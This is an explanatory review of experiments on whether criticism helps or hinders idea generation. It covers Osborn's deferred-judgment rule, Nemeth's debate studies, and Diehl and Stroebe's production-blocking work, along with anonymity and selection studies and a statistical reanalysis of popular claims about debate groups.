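# Experimental evidence on how criticism affects idea generation and creativity

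## The question and how creativity is measured

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how criticism affects the ideas people come up with. Criticism here means a stated negative judgment of an idea or a piece of work, with or without reasons. The question comes up wherever people show unfinished ideas to others, such as in advertising agencies, design firms, laboratories, and AI alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), where colleagues routinely respond to a new proposal by looking for flaws in it.

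Two rival answers have shaped much of the research. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, held that criticism makes people withhold ideas, so it must be postponed. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds that debate, including criticism, makes people think more broadly.

### Osborn and Nemeth

Osborn developed his method at the agency BBDO. According to Puccio and Holinger's *Alex F. Osborn* (2022), the agency's profits plummeted in 1939, Osborn blamed a lack of deliberate creative effort, and he began holding meetings where staff thought up ideas and suspended criticism. The practice became known as brainstorming, and his textbook *Applied Imagination* (1953) spread it to the US Air Force, General Motors and IBM. He gave participants four rules: do not criticize, welcome wild ideas, produce as many ideas as possible, and combine or improve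 the ideas of others.

He based the rule on a distinction between a judicial and a creative frame of mind. The judicial one comes easily, he thought, and school and daily life exercise it constantly. "Everybody loves to be a critic or a judge," he wrote in an early book that Buffalo State University quotes. Judging means looking for what is wrong, while inventing takes enough confidence to say something that may turn out to be silly. Judging too early can stop ideas from coming and even make people lose ideas they already had. The rule therefore covered criticism of one's own ideas as well as other people's.

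Osborn's principle of deferred judgment postpones all evaluation, including criticism, to a separate stage after people have generated ideas. When Puccio and colleagues tested a version of his process, they gave groups 20 minutes to generate ideas and 30 minutes to evaluate them. Osborn also meant brainstorming only for open-ended problems, not for those that mainly require analysis or a choice among a few options. An experiment therefore contradicts him only if it shows that criticism does no harm while people are still producing ideas, not if it shows that criticism improves a finished plan.

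Osborn's claims about groups are more contested. Puccio and Holinger insist that he never said groups outperform individuals, and they quote the 1963 edition of *Applied Imagination*, which recommends group brainstorming only as a supplement to thinking alone. But Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, quote the 1957 edition, in which Osborn wrote that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. It was fair for psychologists to test that numerical claim. However, it is about working together, and is easy to confuse with the claim about criticism.

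Nemeth disputes the advice to delay criticism. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues point out that a ban on criticism stops people from voicing it, but they may still suspect that others are silently judging them. If a group regards criticism as normal and useful, its members may have less to fear from it, and they no longer need to check whether each remark might count as criticism. A competing view can also prompt further thought. This idea comes from Nemeth's work on minority dissent, which is open and sustained disagreement with a group's majority by one or a few of its members. She argues that people who hear such dissent start to consider the issue from several sides, not only the dissenter's.

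Both camps believe that fear of judgment suppresses ideas. They disagree about whether banning criticism or allowing it does more to reduce that fear, and about whether objections are worth hearing immediately. Osborn also thought that a sound objection should send people back to look for alternatives, but he wanted objections held until later.

### Five meanings of "criticism"

Studies that appear under the heading of criticism expose their participants to quite different things:

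- A rule. The experimenter tells a group that it may or may not criticize, as Nemeth and colleagues did, and then leaves the room. The rule affects what members feel free to say. How much they go on to criticize is another matter.
- The expectation of being judged. Diehl and Stroebe told students who were working alone that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas. Nobody commented on anything. Psychologists call the worry that such a setting can produce evaluation apprehension, and it may lead people to hold ideas back.
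- Negative feedback that a person actually receives. Liu, Pei and Pang (2025), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Creative Self-Efficacy, Mindset, and Creativity*, showed each participant a message from a supposed evaluator. It rated their creativity as below average and their solutions as not innovative or practical enough. The researchers had written it in advance, so it had no connection with anyone's answers.
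- Disagreement. Someone defends a different view and keeps defending it, perhaps without calling anybody's idea bad.
- Hostility, meaning contempt or insult directed at the person. Nemeth and colleagues exclude this from their own proposal: the conflict they recommend concerns ideas and not personalities.

Evidence about one kind of criticism is not evidence about another. A group that is allowed to criticize may do so only twice in 20 minutes, and politely, so its results would not show how people respond to a harsh review. A canned message that someone's work is below average contains nothing to act on, whereas a colleague who finds the specific step at which a plan fails has supplied information. Real criticism mixes these kinds. A scathing referee report combines negative feedback, disagreement and hostility, and if its recipient stops producing ideas, nobody can tell from that case alone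 which of the three was responsible.

### Tasks and scores

Most of the experiments use tasks that have no single right answer. The best known is the Alternate Uses Task, in which people list unusual uses for a common object such as a brick, often in two or three minutes. It measures divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to one question. Group studies tend to use practical problems. For example, Nemeth and colleagues gave groups 20 minutes to suggest ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. The topic can matter because some questions give people little reason to fear for their reputation. Diehl and Stroebe remark that participants competed to be silly when an earlier experiment asked what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb.

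The simplest score is fluency, the number of ideas left after removing repeats. Flexibility is the number of categories the ideas fall into. Ritter and Ferguson (2017), in *Happy creativity*, give the example of someone who would use a brick to build a house, a wall and a garage. Those three ideas fall into one category, while building a house, breaking a window and holding pens fall into three. Flexibility most closely matches Nemeth's claim that people think more widely, but brainstorming studies have mostly counted ideas.

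Originality, meaning how rare or novel an idea is, takes more work to score. Some researchers score it by rarity. Liu and colleagues gave an answer two points if it made up at most 1 percent of all answers, one point if it made up more than 1 and up to 5 percent, and none above that. *The rhythmic mind*, a study of music and creativity, set the upper cutoff at 2 percent, so scores from different experiments are not directly comparable. Rarity also depends on how many people took part, and a nonsensical answer can be very rare.

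Other researchers use trained judges, who can discount nonsense but who get tired and cost money. Judges can also agree without distinguishing much between ideas. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, used ratings of 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, suggested by students and ChatGPT-4o. The two judges agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but 94 percent of the scores were 2 on a five-point scale. When judges use so little of the scale, differences between groups shrink to fractions of a point. The same study tried three automatic scoring systems. All three rated ChatGPT's answers above the students', but this difference disappeared once the researchers took account of how elaborate the answers were. This is a problem for research on criticism because people who expect objections may explain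 their ideas at greater length, and automatic systems could score the extra detail as originality.

A creative idea should also be useful, meaning effective and practical. Diehl and Stroebe had raters score originality and feasibility separately and found that the scores were uncorrelated, so a gain in originality does not imply a gain in usefulness.

Researchers then have to turn many ratings into one number, and how they do it can decide the result. Ritter and Ferguson add up the ratings of all of a person's ideas, arguing that audiences care how many highly creative ideas someone has had. But a sum does not measure that, because five dull ideas rated 1 score the same as one brilliant idea rated 5. Summed scores also follow fluency so closely that *Creativity across the lifespan* warns against interpreting the two independently. An average avoids this problem but lowers a person's score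 for every weak idea, including those that could be discarded without loss.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that most organizations need their best idea to be as good as possible. A firm that develops one product would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 merely good ones. As a made-up example, suppose two groups work on the traffic problem and outside judges rate every idea from 1 to 10.

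| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 |
| Fluency | 12 | 6 |
| Sum of ratings | 50 | 22 |
| Average rating | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Ideas rated 5 or higher | 4 | 2 |
| Best idea | 6 | 9 |

Group A does better on every measure except the best idea, which is the one a city would build. But if Group B fails to recognize its best idea and puts forward the one rated 5, Group A wins.

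Girotra and colleagues name four things that determine how good a group's final idea is: the number of ideas, their average quality, the spread of their quality, and the group's ability to pick out the good ones. A gain in one of the first three can offset a loss in another. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the typical distance from the mean), the expected quality of the best of 20 independent ideas is μ + 1.87σ. For 40 ideas it is μ + 2.16σ. Doubling the number of ideas adds only 0.29σ, and a group with 20 ideas could make up the difference if its ideas varied about 16 percent more in quality. So a rule that halves the number of ideas a group produces may still raise the quality of its best one. The groups they studied were poor at picking out the good ideas, and the correlation between their own rankings and those of outside judges stayed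 below 0.2.

### Reading the experiments

A correlation (r) measures how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and its square is the share of variation the two have in common. In one experiment with 48 school students, Diehl and Stroebe found r = .82 between the number of ideas and the number of good ideas, which is about two thirds of the variation, so they stopped rating quality in their later experiments. But this experiment varied whether people worked alone or together and whether they expected a personal or a pooled assessment, not whether they were criticized. Criticism might remove mainly the bad ideas, which would weaken the link between quantity and quality.

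Researchers test the effect of talking in a group by comparing the group with a nominal group, which has the same number of people working alone. They pool the nominal group's ideas and remove the duplicates. The group sizes must match because four people would produce more ideas than one even if talking had no effect. If the talking group produces fewer ideas, one possible reason is evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged. Another is production blocking, which occurs because only one person can speak at a time, so the others forget or drop ideas while they wait. Members may also leave the work to one another. Lower output in talking groups therefore doesn't by itself show that criticism reduces idea generation. To isolate the effect of criticism, an experimenter has to change only the rule about criticism.

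In a randomized experiment, chance decides which participants get which treatment, so on average the groups differ only in their treatment. If their results then differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. Liu and colleagues gave everyone negative feedback, so their study can show which people did better afterwards, but not whether they would have done just as well without the feedback.

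The effect size d expresses the difference between two groups' means in units of their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Puccio and Holinger report that untrained groups under Osborn's rules averaged 45.36 ideas (SD 22.29), while groups also told to criticize averaged 35.73 (SD 28.68). If both conditions had equal numbers of groups, d is just under 0.4. It is not larger because groups within each condition differed from one another by far more than the roughly ten ideas separating the two averages.

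A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, confidence in one's own creativity was associated with a larger increase in the number of solutions after negative feedback, but only among people who had little belief that creativity can grow. Moderators can explain why two sound experiments reach opposite results, but a researcher who checks enough combinations will find some apparent moderators by chance. Liu and colleagues tested six outcomes, and belief in growth made a statistically significant difference in two of them.

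## Experiments on the brainstorming rule against criticism

### The first comparisons

Researchers can test Osborn's rule by giving the same problem to people who follow it and people who don't, then counting their ideas. Psychologists at the University of Buffalo, which offered a semester course in brainstorming, ran such tests in the late 1950s. *The Effects of Brainstorming Instructions and Cohesiveness on Group Problem Solving* (Ruh, 1967) describes these tests and reports Ruh's own experiment.

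Meadow, Parnes and Reese (1959) asked students near the end of the Buffalo course to list uses for a coat hanger and a broom, under brainstorming instructions and under instructions not to brainstorm. The students produced significantly more good uses when brainstorming. But they had practiced the method for a semester, so they were better prepared for that condition and could easily guess that it was supposed to go better. They also brainstormed better when they did it first than when they did it second. Osborn could have taken this as a sign that early judgment drives ideas away, but the students may have lost interest by the second round.

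Parnes and Meadow (1959) included people who had not taken the course. Brainstorming instructions again led to more good solutions, and so did training.

Other researchers soon found simpler instructions that worked about as well. Gerlach and colleagues (1964) randomly gave people one of six versions of the hanger problem, each with different instructions. People told to be creative and original gave as many high-quality answers as people given the brainstorming rules. Perhaps the rules helped mainly by making clear that bizarre uses count, which people can't tell when they are only asked to list uses for a hanger. Johnson and colleagues (1967) compared asking for as many solutions as possible with asking for just one. Asking for as many as possible produced more good solutions but also more poor ones, and the average quality fell.

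All these participants worked alone, but Osborn had designed his rules for meetings. Ruh therefore put 128 male students into 32 groups of four and gave half the groups a version of Osborn's rules. Those groups heard that only quantity counted, that they should not judge any idea, and that "silly" or "wild" solutions were fine. The other groups heard that the problems had many possible solutions of varying quality and were asked to present the best ones they could. Every group spent ten minutes on each of five problems. Ruh then rated all the solutions on a seven-point scale without knowing which group they came from, and counted a rating of 5 or more as superior.

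| Problem | Ideas, with rules | Ideas, without | Superior ideas, with rules | Superior ideas, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions from a chart | 8.3 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Sentences using four given words | 36.8 | 23.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Titles for a story | 47.9 | 33.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Effects of abolishing student rules | 10.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Captions for a cartoon | 39.2 | 29.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
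| Sum | 143 | 100 | 15.2 | 9.2 |

The rules significantly increased the number of ideas on all five problems, but significantly increased the number of superior ideas only for the story titles. Ruh concluded that the results cast considerable doubt on the claim that brainstorming makes groups more creative. That seems too harsh. With 16 groups on each side, only a large difference could reach significance, and the groups with the rules had more superior ideas on all five problems. This is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would give, because the same groups did all five problems. Added up over the problems, the groups with the rules had about 15 superior ideas and the others about 9. Superior ideas were also a slightly larger share of all ideas with the rules, at about 11 percent against 9.

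Ruh's experiment also provides a rough test of why the rules worked. Half of his groups were made up of members of the same college fraternity, who liked one another more than people in the other groups did. The fraternity groups had more ideas on every problem, and a significantly larger number of superior ideas on two. Ruh suggests that their ideas were better because friends have less reason to fear ridicule. That fear could also limit the number of ideas. If the rules worked by removing it, they should have helped strangers more than friends. But on four of the five problems, the rules increased the number of ideas more among the friends. Only one of these differences was significant, so this is at most weak evidence against that explanation.

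### Four rules at once

Ruh's two sets of instructions differed on all four of Osborn's rules, not only the ban on criticism. The Buffalo experiments have the same problem. If people given four rules do better than people given none, any one of the rules or some combination could be responsible. The ban on criticism might have no effect, or even do some harm that the other three rules outweigh.

Feinberg and Nemeth write in *The “rules” of brainstorming* that most research finds groups perform better with the rules than with no specific rules. That fairly describes what researchers compared, although Parnes and Meadow, whom they cite for it, tested people working alone. The finding is not evidence that groups do better because nobody criticizes.

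The request for quantity is the most obvious rival explanation, because most of these experiments counted ideas. *Brainstorming Rules as Assigned Goals* (Litchfield, 2009) treated the rules as a set of goals and compared them with a plain quantity goal. The rules alone produced no more ideas than a vague request for many ideas. They did help when people also had a specific and difficult target, such as 30 ideas in ten minutes. So the other rules may help, but only when people are already trying hard to reach a number. *Considering the rules of brainstorming in untrained idea generating groups* (Henningsen and Henningsen, 2022) describes a study by Paulus, Kohn and Arditti (2011), which also found that asking for quantity produced more ideas than not asking for it. Asking for quantity also did better than asking for quality or for both.

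Goals can also target something other than quantity. *Directing idea generation using brainstorming with specific novelty goals* (Litchfield, Fan and Brown, 2011) reports a field experiment that tested a specific, difficult novelty goal with students. Among students committed to the goal, it led to more novel and more creative ideas than the brainstorming rules alone, whether or not it was combined with those rules. The gain remained after the researchers controlled for the number of ideas. Telling people what kind of idea to look for can therefore improve on Osborn's rules alone, without requiring a decision about whether to allow criticism.

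Henningsen and Henningsen tried to separate the rules in another way. They asked 188 students in small groups to think of uses for a typewriter and gave them no brainstorming rules. Afterwards the students rated how far their group had done each thing Osborn recommends. For example, they rated on a six-point scale whether members had pointed out flaws in the ideas. The average student contributed about seven ideas.

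Only building on other people's ideas was significantly associated with output. Each additional point on that scale went with about 0.95 more ideas per person. Each additional point for refraining from evaluation went with 0.40 more ideas, as Osborn predicted, but chance would produce an association this strong about 9 percent of the time if there were no real relationship. The figures for wild ideas and for a focus on quantity were close to zero.

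These findings don't establish that building on ideas works and withholding criticism doesn't. The researchers counted even slight variations as new ideas, so using a typewriter as a helmet and using it as a football helmet were two ideas. Groups that varied earlier suggestions were therefore bound to score well. The researchers also didn't assign groups to evaluate ideas or not, so evaluation may have been a result of low output, since groups that run short of ideas may start discussing the few they have. Most groups reported a strong focus on quantity, and with so little variation between groups, an effect of that focus would have been hard to detect.

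None of these studies varied only the ban on criticism. Nemeth and colleagues came closer by telling some groups to debate and criticize.

### Talking groups and people working alone

Writers sometimes cite a different experiment, Taylor, Berry and Block (1958), as proof that the ban on criticism fails. In it, 96 Yale students worked for 12 minutes on each of three problems, including how to attract more European tourists to the United States. Half the students worked in groups of four and half worked alone. The nominal groups formed from those who worked alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that worked together.

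This result contradicts Osborn's claim that people think up more ideas together. But the two conditions differed in whether people talked, not in the rules they followed. Everyone was under the same four rules, including the ban on criticism, so the result can't show what effect the ban has.

The finding is well supported. Diehl and Stroebe list 22 experiments that compared nominal groups with groups that talked. The nominal groups had more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. The finding also holds for people who aren't students. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, tested 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company. Everyone brainstormed some problems alone and others in a team of four. In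 23 of the 24 teams, the members produced a larger number of different ideas when working alone, with no loss of quality.

The fear of silent judgment that Nemeth and colleagues describe could still explain the lost ideas. If it did, that would suggest a ban on spoken criticism doesn't go far enough. By the 1980s the evidence was mixed. Collaros and Anderson (1969) told members of some groups that all the other members had experience of such groups. Those groups produced the fewest ideas, and their members reported feeling more inhibited than members who were told nothing about anyone's experience. Maginn and Harris (1980), however, told people working alone that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and their output didn't fall significantly.

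### Diehl and Stroebe's four experiments

Diehl and Stroebe compared this explanation with two others, free riding (group members leave the work to one another) and production blocking (they have to wait their turn). All their participants brainstormed under Osborn's rules, usually for 15 minutes, and spoke their ideas into a microphone.

The first experiment tested whether groups lose ideas because their members free ride, leaving the work to others. Forty-eight boys from a high school in Tübingen, Germany, suggested ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, either in groups of four or alone. The researchers told some of them that each person's own output would count in the comparison, and told the others that only the pooled output of four people would count. If free riding causes the loss, personal assessment should close most of the gap between the groups and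 the boys working alone.

Assessing each member's ideas individually raised output much less than having people work alone. Talking groups averaged 23.7 ideas when only the group total counted and 32.3 when members were assessed individually. The corresponding figures for four people working alone were 64.7 and 84.3. Whether people talked or worked alone accounted for 83 percent of the variation in output, and the assessment instructions accounted for about 8 percent.

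**Evaluation apprehension.** Diehl and Stroebe tested whether fear of judgment reduces output. They had 36 students brainstorm alone and told some of them that judges behind a mirror would rate their ideas, or that psychology classes would watch them on video. These students averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for students who were told neither.

So fear of judgment can matter, contrary to Maginn and Harris, but this doesn't yet show that it is why groups do worse. The third experiment, with 64 students, varied whether they talked or worked alone, whether assessment was personal or collective, and whether the supposed judges and video audience were present. Diehl and Stroebe reasoned that if group members already fear one another, an additional audience should make little difference to them but should hurt people working alone, who were relaxed to begin with.

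Under personal assessment, the audience reduced the output of talking groups from 52.5 to 40 ideas and that of nominal groups from 102 to 66. Under collective assessment, it had almost no effect on either. The drop was somewhat larger for people working alone, as the fear explanation predicts, but the difference was far from significant. Whether people talked or worked alone still accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation.

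This is weaker evidence against the fear explanation than it may look. The 64 students made only 16 groups, two in each of the eight conditions, and Diehl and Stroebe acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect the predicted pattern. They also point out that the prediction assumes people who already fear their colleagues can't become more afraid when judges arrive. If they can, the judges could hurt both kinds of group equally.

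**Production blocking.** The fourth experiment is the most persuasive. Nobody can remove waiting from a normal conversation, so Diehl and Stroebe added it to solitary work. They put students in separate rooms, each with a panel of four lights. When a student spoke, a sensor switched on that student's light in every room, and the light went out 1.5 seconds after the student stopped. In two of the conditions, students could speak only when no other light was on. The 60 participants suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany.

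| Condition | Had to wait for others | Heard others' ideas | Average ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary talking group | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights to be ignored | No | No | 102.7 |
| Ordinary work alone | No | No | 106.0 |

Having to wait was enough to reduce the output of people in separate rooms to the level of a talking group, or slightly below it. The contrast between waiting and not waiting accounted for 96 percent of the variation between the five conditions. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference is so large that the small sample matters less than it did in the third experiment.

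The row with lights only bears most directly on criticism. These students knew they couldn't hear one another, so they had no reason to fear what the other three would think of their ideas. Their output stayed low anyway, but it recovered among students who did not have to wait.

The reason waiting does so much damage is less clear. The groups did not run out of time, since talk filled only 73 percent of the session. Listening to others did not seem to be the problem either, because students who heard nothing did not do significantly better. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind and don't develop new ones while holding them. Later work reviewed in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014) supports the view that blocking interferes with thinking. The same research program found signs that other people's ideas can stimulate new ones, so exchanging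 ideas without waiting might be useful.

Diehl and Stroebe's four experiments show that fear of judgment is at most a small part of why brainstorming groups produce less than people working alone. They don't show whether Osborn's rule against criticism works, because every group was told not to criticize and so there was no comparison group without the rule. Diehl and Stroebe say the brainstorming rules exist to free members from fear of judgment. The ban may therefore have worked very well, or it may have been unnecessary because students who had just met would have been polite anyway.

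### Hiding people's names

Another way to reduce the fear of judgment is to let people submit ideas anonymously. The ideas are still evaluated, but they aren't linked to the people who proposed them. Wöllner, Schweisfurth and Brem (2026), in *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance*, tested this in two field experiments with students at German and Dutch universities. Working individually, each student proposed up to ten new products or services for the student market.

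The researchers compared three conditions. In the anonymous condition, evaluators would never learn who wrote each idea. In the named condition, evaluators would see the writers' names, and the organizers would announce who wrote the best three ideas. In the third condition, which the researchers call mixed anonymity, evaluators would not see names, but the organizers would afterwards reveal who wrote the top three. This was meant to help people feel safe while thinking and still give them some reward for effort.

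The first experiment randomly assigned 216 students to the three conditions. Students averaged fewer than four ideas each. Anonymous students averaged 0.36 fewer ideas than students in the mixed-anonymity condition, and named students averaged 0.28 fewer, but neither difference was significant. Ratings by judges who did not know the conditions showed no significant differences in novelty or value to users. However, the judges agreed poorly about novelty in part of the sample, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

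In the second experiment, each of 192 students worked under all three conditions, with a different problem in each, which made the comparison more sensitive by removing differences between people. Again the conditions did not differ significantly in the number of ideas or their value. On a seven-point scale, ideas in the mixed condition scored 0.43 points higher for novelty than those in the anonymous condition and 0.28 points higher than those in the named condition (d of about 0.22 and 0.14). GPT-4 rated the ideas, and its novelty ratings had correlated at .88 with those of human judges in a separate test.

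In both experiments, students who reported more apprehension had fewer ideas, but their ideas were not significantly less novel. In the second experiment, anonymous students reported significantly less apprehension than students in the mixed condition, but their ideas were less novel. If apprehension were holding back unusual ideas, the anonymous students should have had more novel ones. The prospect of recognition may have mattered more than apprehension, although Wöllner and colleagues did not measure that.

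This finding may not generalize to settings where people are very afraid. Average apprehension was only about 2.8 on a seven-point scale, so anonymity had little to reduce. An employee who contradicts a manager may risk far more than a student who suggests a snack to an unknown evaluator. The association between apprehension and fewer ideas is also only a correlation, and people may become nervous because they can't think of anything.

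### Judging afterwards

Since Osborn only wanted to postpone judgment, his method's success also depends on whether separating idea generation from judgment helps and whether people then choose well. Rietzschel (2005) noted in *From Quantity to Quality* that the support for separating the stages was only indirect, and he tested both questions together.

Rietzschel asked 138 psychology students at the University of Amsterdam for ideas to improve teaching in their department. They were divided into groups of three, whose members either talked together or worked alone, and then picked their four best ideas. Everyone received Osborn's brainstorming rules. Some received two separate tasks, with up to 30 minutes to generate ideas and then up to 30 minutes to select. Others received both instructions at the start, with 60 minutes to use as they liked.

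People working alone produced more ideas without the strict separation. Three of them together averaged 67.7 ideas when they had a single combined task and 46.4 when they had two. With the combined task, they spent longer generating ideas and had slightly more ideas per minute. Talking groups produced about the same number either way (25.9 and 28.8), but they worked more slowly with the combined task, at 0.78 ideas per minute instead of 1.34. Rietzschel suspects that the approaching selection made group members worry more about evaluation and explain their ideas at greater length, which left the others waiting.

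Video recordings showed that every group with the combined task generated its ideas first and began to select only afterwards. The experiment therefore compared an imposed separation of the two activities with a voluntary one, so the result isn't quite evidence against deferring judgment when one works alone. It also provides little evidence about what happens when someone objects to each idea as it comes up. It does show that people can still produce plenty of ideas when they know a selection is coming.

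The results on selection are more troubling for Osborn, although there is strong evidence for his argument that producing more ideas yields more good ones. Parnes and Meadow found a correlation of .69 between the number of ideas and the number of good ones. *Does quantity generate quality? (2005)* gives a correlation of .893 for 69 groups of three to eight people, though larger groups may well have produced more ideas of every quality. Rietzschel found the same pattern. His nominal groups averaged 13.1 ideas that were above average in both originality and feasibility, compared with 4.2 for his talking groups.

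Yet the nominal groups did not choose better ideas. On five-point scales, the favorites of both kinds of group scored about 1.5 for originality and 3.8 for feasibility, close to the average of everything they had produced, so drawing ideas at random would have worked about as well. The number of good ideas a group had was unrelated to the originality (r = .02) or feasibility (r = .09) of the ideas it chose. The students were nevertheless satisfied with their choices.

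The design may explain part of this. Members of nominal groups saw and chose from only their own ideas, so they could not benefit from the other two members' ideas. Rietzschel describes two earlier studies in which people generated ideas alone and then chose together from the pooled list. These groups selected more original ideas than groups that had talked throughout in Putman and Paulus (2003), but not in Faure (2004). Rietzschel doubts that pooling would have helped his own groups, but Putman and Paulus's result suggests that it sometimes helps.

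The students may also have had different standards from the researchers. They were discussing their own courses, and many of the conversations centered on specific complaints. Rietzschel checked this in a second study, in which 30 students each received a list of ideas from the first study and picked the best four. Half were told to choose original and feasible ideas. They reported using these criteria more than the others did, but their choices were no better. Students in both conditions said they had favored ideas that they wanted to see carried out and that dealt with problems they had experienced. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* describes a related finding from this line of research, that people tend to prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

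A department that wants better teaching can reasonably choose a useful idea over an original one. But this preference limits what a ban on criticism can achieve, because any unusual ideas the ban brings out are of little use if the same people later pass them over. In Rietzschel's second study, nobody gave the students reasons for or against any idea before they chose, so the study doesn't show whether good criticism at that point would have improved their choices.

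## Experiments that encouraged groups to criticize

Nemeth and colleagues tested Osborn's ban on criticism directly, with students in Berkeley and Paris. Their results do not prove that criticism makes groups more creative, although popular articles have cited the experiment as proof.

### One traffic problem, three instructions

In Berkeley, 265 women took part in groups of five, and the researchers kept 52 groups after dropping one that had misunderstood the instructions. Each group had 20 minutes to suggest ways to reduce traffic congestion in the San Francisco Bay Area. One randomly chosen member wrote down every idea while the other four talked. In Paris, 175 women and 30 men suggested ways to reduce congestion there, in single-sex groups, and the researchers kept 39 groups.

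The experimenter described the problem to every group and asked for as many good solutions as possible. Some groups heard nothing else, which Nemeth and colleagues call the "minimal" condition. The others also heard that the best way to find good solutions is to think of many, and that they should say anything that came to mind. In the brainstorming condition, the experimenter added that most studies advise against criticism and that members should not criticize anyone else's ideas. In the debate condition, the experimenter said instead that most studies suggest they "SHOULD debate and even criticize each other's ideas". The groups then worked on the problem on their own.

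Only the comparison between brainstorming and debate groups tests the ban on criticism. Unlike minimal groups, debate groups were also given an extra push for quantity and told that wild ideas were welcome, so a difference between those two conditions might have nothing to do with criticism. No groups got this encouragement without any remark about criticism. Even if debate groups did much better than brainstorming groups, it would therefore be unclear whether inviting criticism had helped or banning it had hurt.

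The averages below come from the 2003 working paper. Nemeth and colleagues published the study in the *European Journal of Social Psychology* in 2004.

| Instructions | Ideas per group, Berkeley | Ideas per group, Paris | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 19.78 | 15.50 | 17.91 |
| Brainstorming (do not criticize) | 23.65 | 18.29 | 21.23 |
| Debate (do criticize) | 24.82 | 21.00 | 23.1 |
| Debate's lead over minimal | 25% | 35% | 29% |
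| Debate's lead over brainstorming | 5% | 15% | 9% |

Across the two countries combined, groups given debate instructions had more ideas than groups given minimal instructions. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time (F(1, 59) = 10.81). Brainstorming groups also had more ideas than minimal groups, but this difference just missed significance (p < .06).

Debate groups, however, produced about two more ideas on average than brainstorming groups (F(1, 58) = 1.56, d ≈ 0.3). Chance could easily produce such a difference, which was not significant in either country alone. The data are compatible with anything from about one idea fewer in debate groups to about five more. An experiment would need roughly 160 groups per condition to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size, and Nemeth and colleagues had about 31.

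The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether inviting criticism increases the number of ideas. Debate groups had 5.2 more ideas than minimal groups, but most of that advantage also appeared without any criticism, since brainstorming groups had 3.3 more than minimal groups.

Groups told to criticize still did at least about as well as groups told not to, which is a problem for Osborn's theory. If he was right, they should have done much worse. Nemeth and colleagues point out that if fear of criticism is the main obstacle to having ideas, groups told to criticize should even have done worse than groups given no special instructions.

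Some details in the working paper conflict. It reports 39 French groups, but its test statistics fit 42, and the combined averages are correct only if there were 14 French groups per condition. The French table marks the debate and minimal conditions as not significantly different, while the text reports a significant difference. According to the discussion, American debate groups had marginally more ideas in the group session than brainstorming groups, although the test gave an F of only 0.28. These conflicts don't change the overall pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

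### The measure on which debate won

After the 20 minutes, members separately wrote down any solutions they had thought of but not mentioned, and any new ones. The researchers expected debate to keep people thinking after the discussion. In Berkeley, members of minimal groups each added 0.92 ideas on average, compared with 1.68 in brainstorming groups and 2.06 in debate groups. Brainstorming and debate groups both added significantly more than minimal groups, but the difference between the two was negligible. In Paris the order was reversed, with 1.75 ideas under minimal instructions, 1.38 under brainstorming and 1.29 under debate, but none of those differences was significant.

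Nemeth and colleagues then calculated a "total production" score for each person by adding a quarter of the group's ideas to the ideas that person wrote down afterwards. Debate did score higher than brainstorming on this measure, by 7.44 to 6.85 with both countries combined (p < .04). This difference is the main statistical support for the claim that telling people to criticize works better than telling them not to.

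Debate's 0.59-point lead in members' average totals is weak evidence, because the test treated the four members of each group as independent. Each member's total included the same group score, which made up more than three quarters of the average total. About 0.47 points of the lead came from ideas the groups produced together, and that difference wasn't significant when the researchers counted each group once. Counting each group's score four times made the sample look much larger than it was.

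A standard, approximate correction for clustering divides F by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the scores of people in the same cluster. Here m is 4, and the variation implied by the paper's own tests puts ρ at about 0.45. The correction reduces the reported F of 4.27 to about 1.8 and raises p from below .04 to about .18. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value of ρ, since even a correlation of 0.1 would raise p above the usual threshold of .05.

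Another weakness of the score is that the working paper describes no step for removing duplicates, so two members of a group who wrote down the same new idea afterwards could each get credit for it. A discussion that gave several members the same idea would therefore have counted as higher production.

### The 20 percent in popular accounts

The journalist Jonah Lehrer made the experiment famous in January 2012 with an article in *The New Yorker*. According to The Aquila Report's *groupthink the brainstorming myth*, he wrote that brainstorming groups "slightly outperformed" groups without instructions, while debate groups were "the most creative by far" and had nearly 20 percent more ideas. In a column on the business site SmartBrief, that figure is a comparison with people using traditional brainstorming.

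The working paper doesn't show this. In Berkeley, the site Lehrer described, debate groups had 5 percent more ideas than brainstorming groups. Brainstorming groups had 20 percent more ideas than groups with minimal instructions, a difference Lehrer called slight. Debate groups had 25 percent more ideas than groups with minimal instructions, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of criticism.

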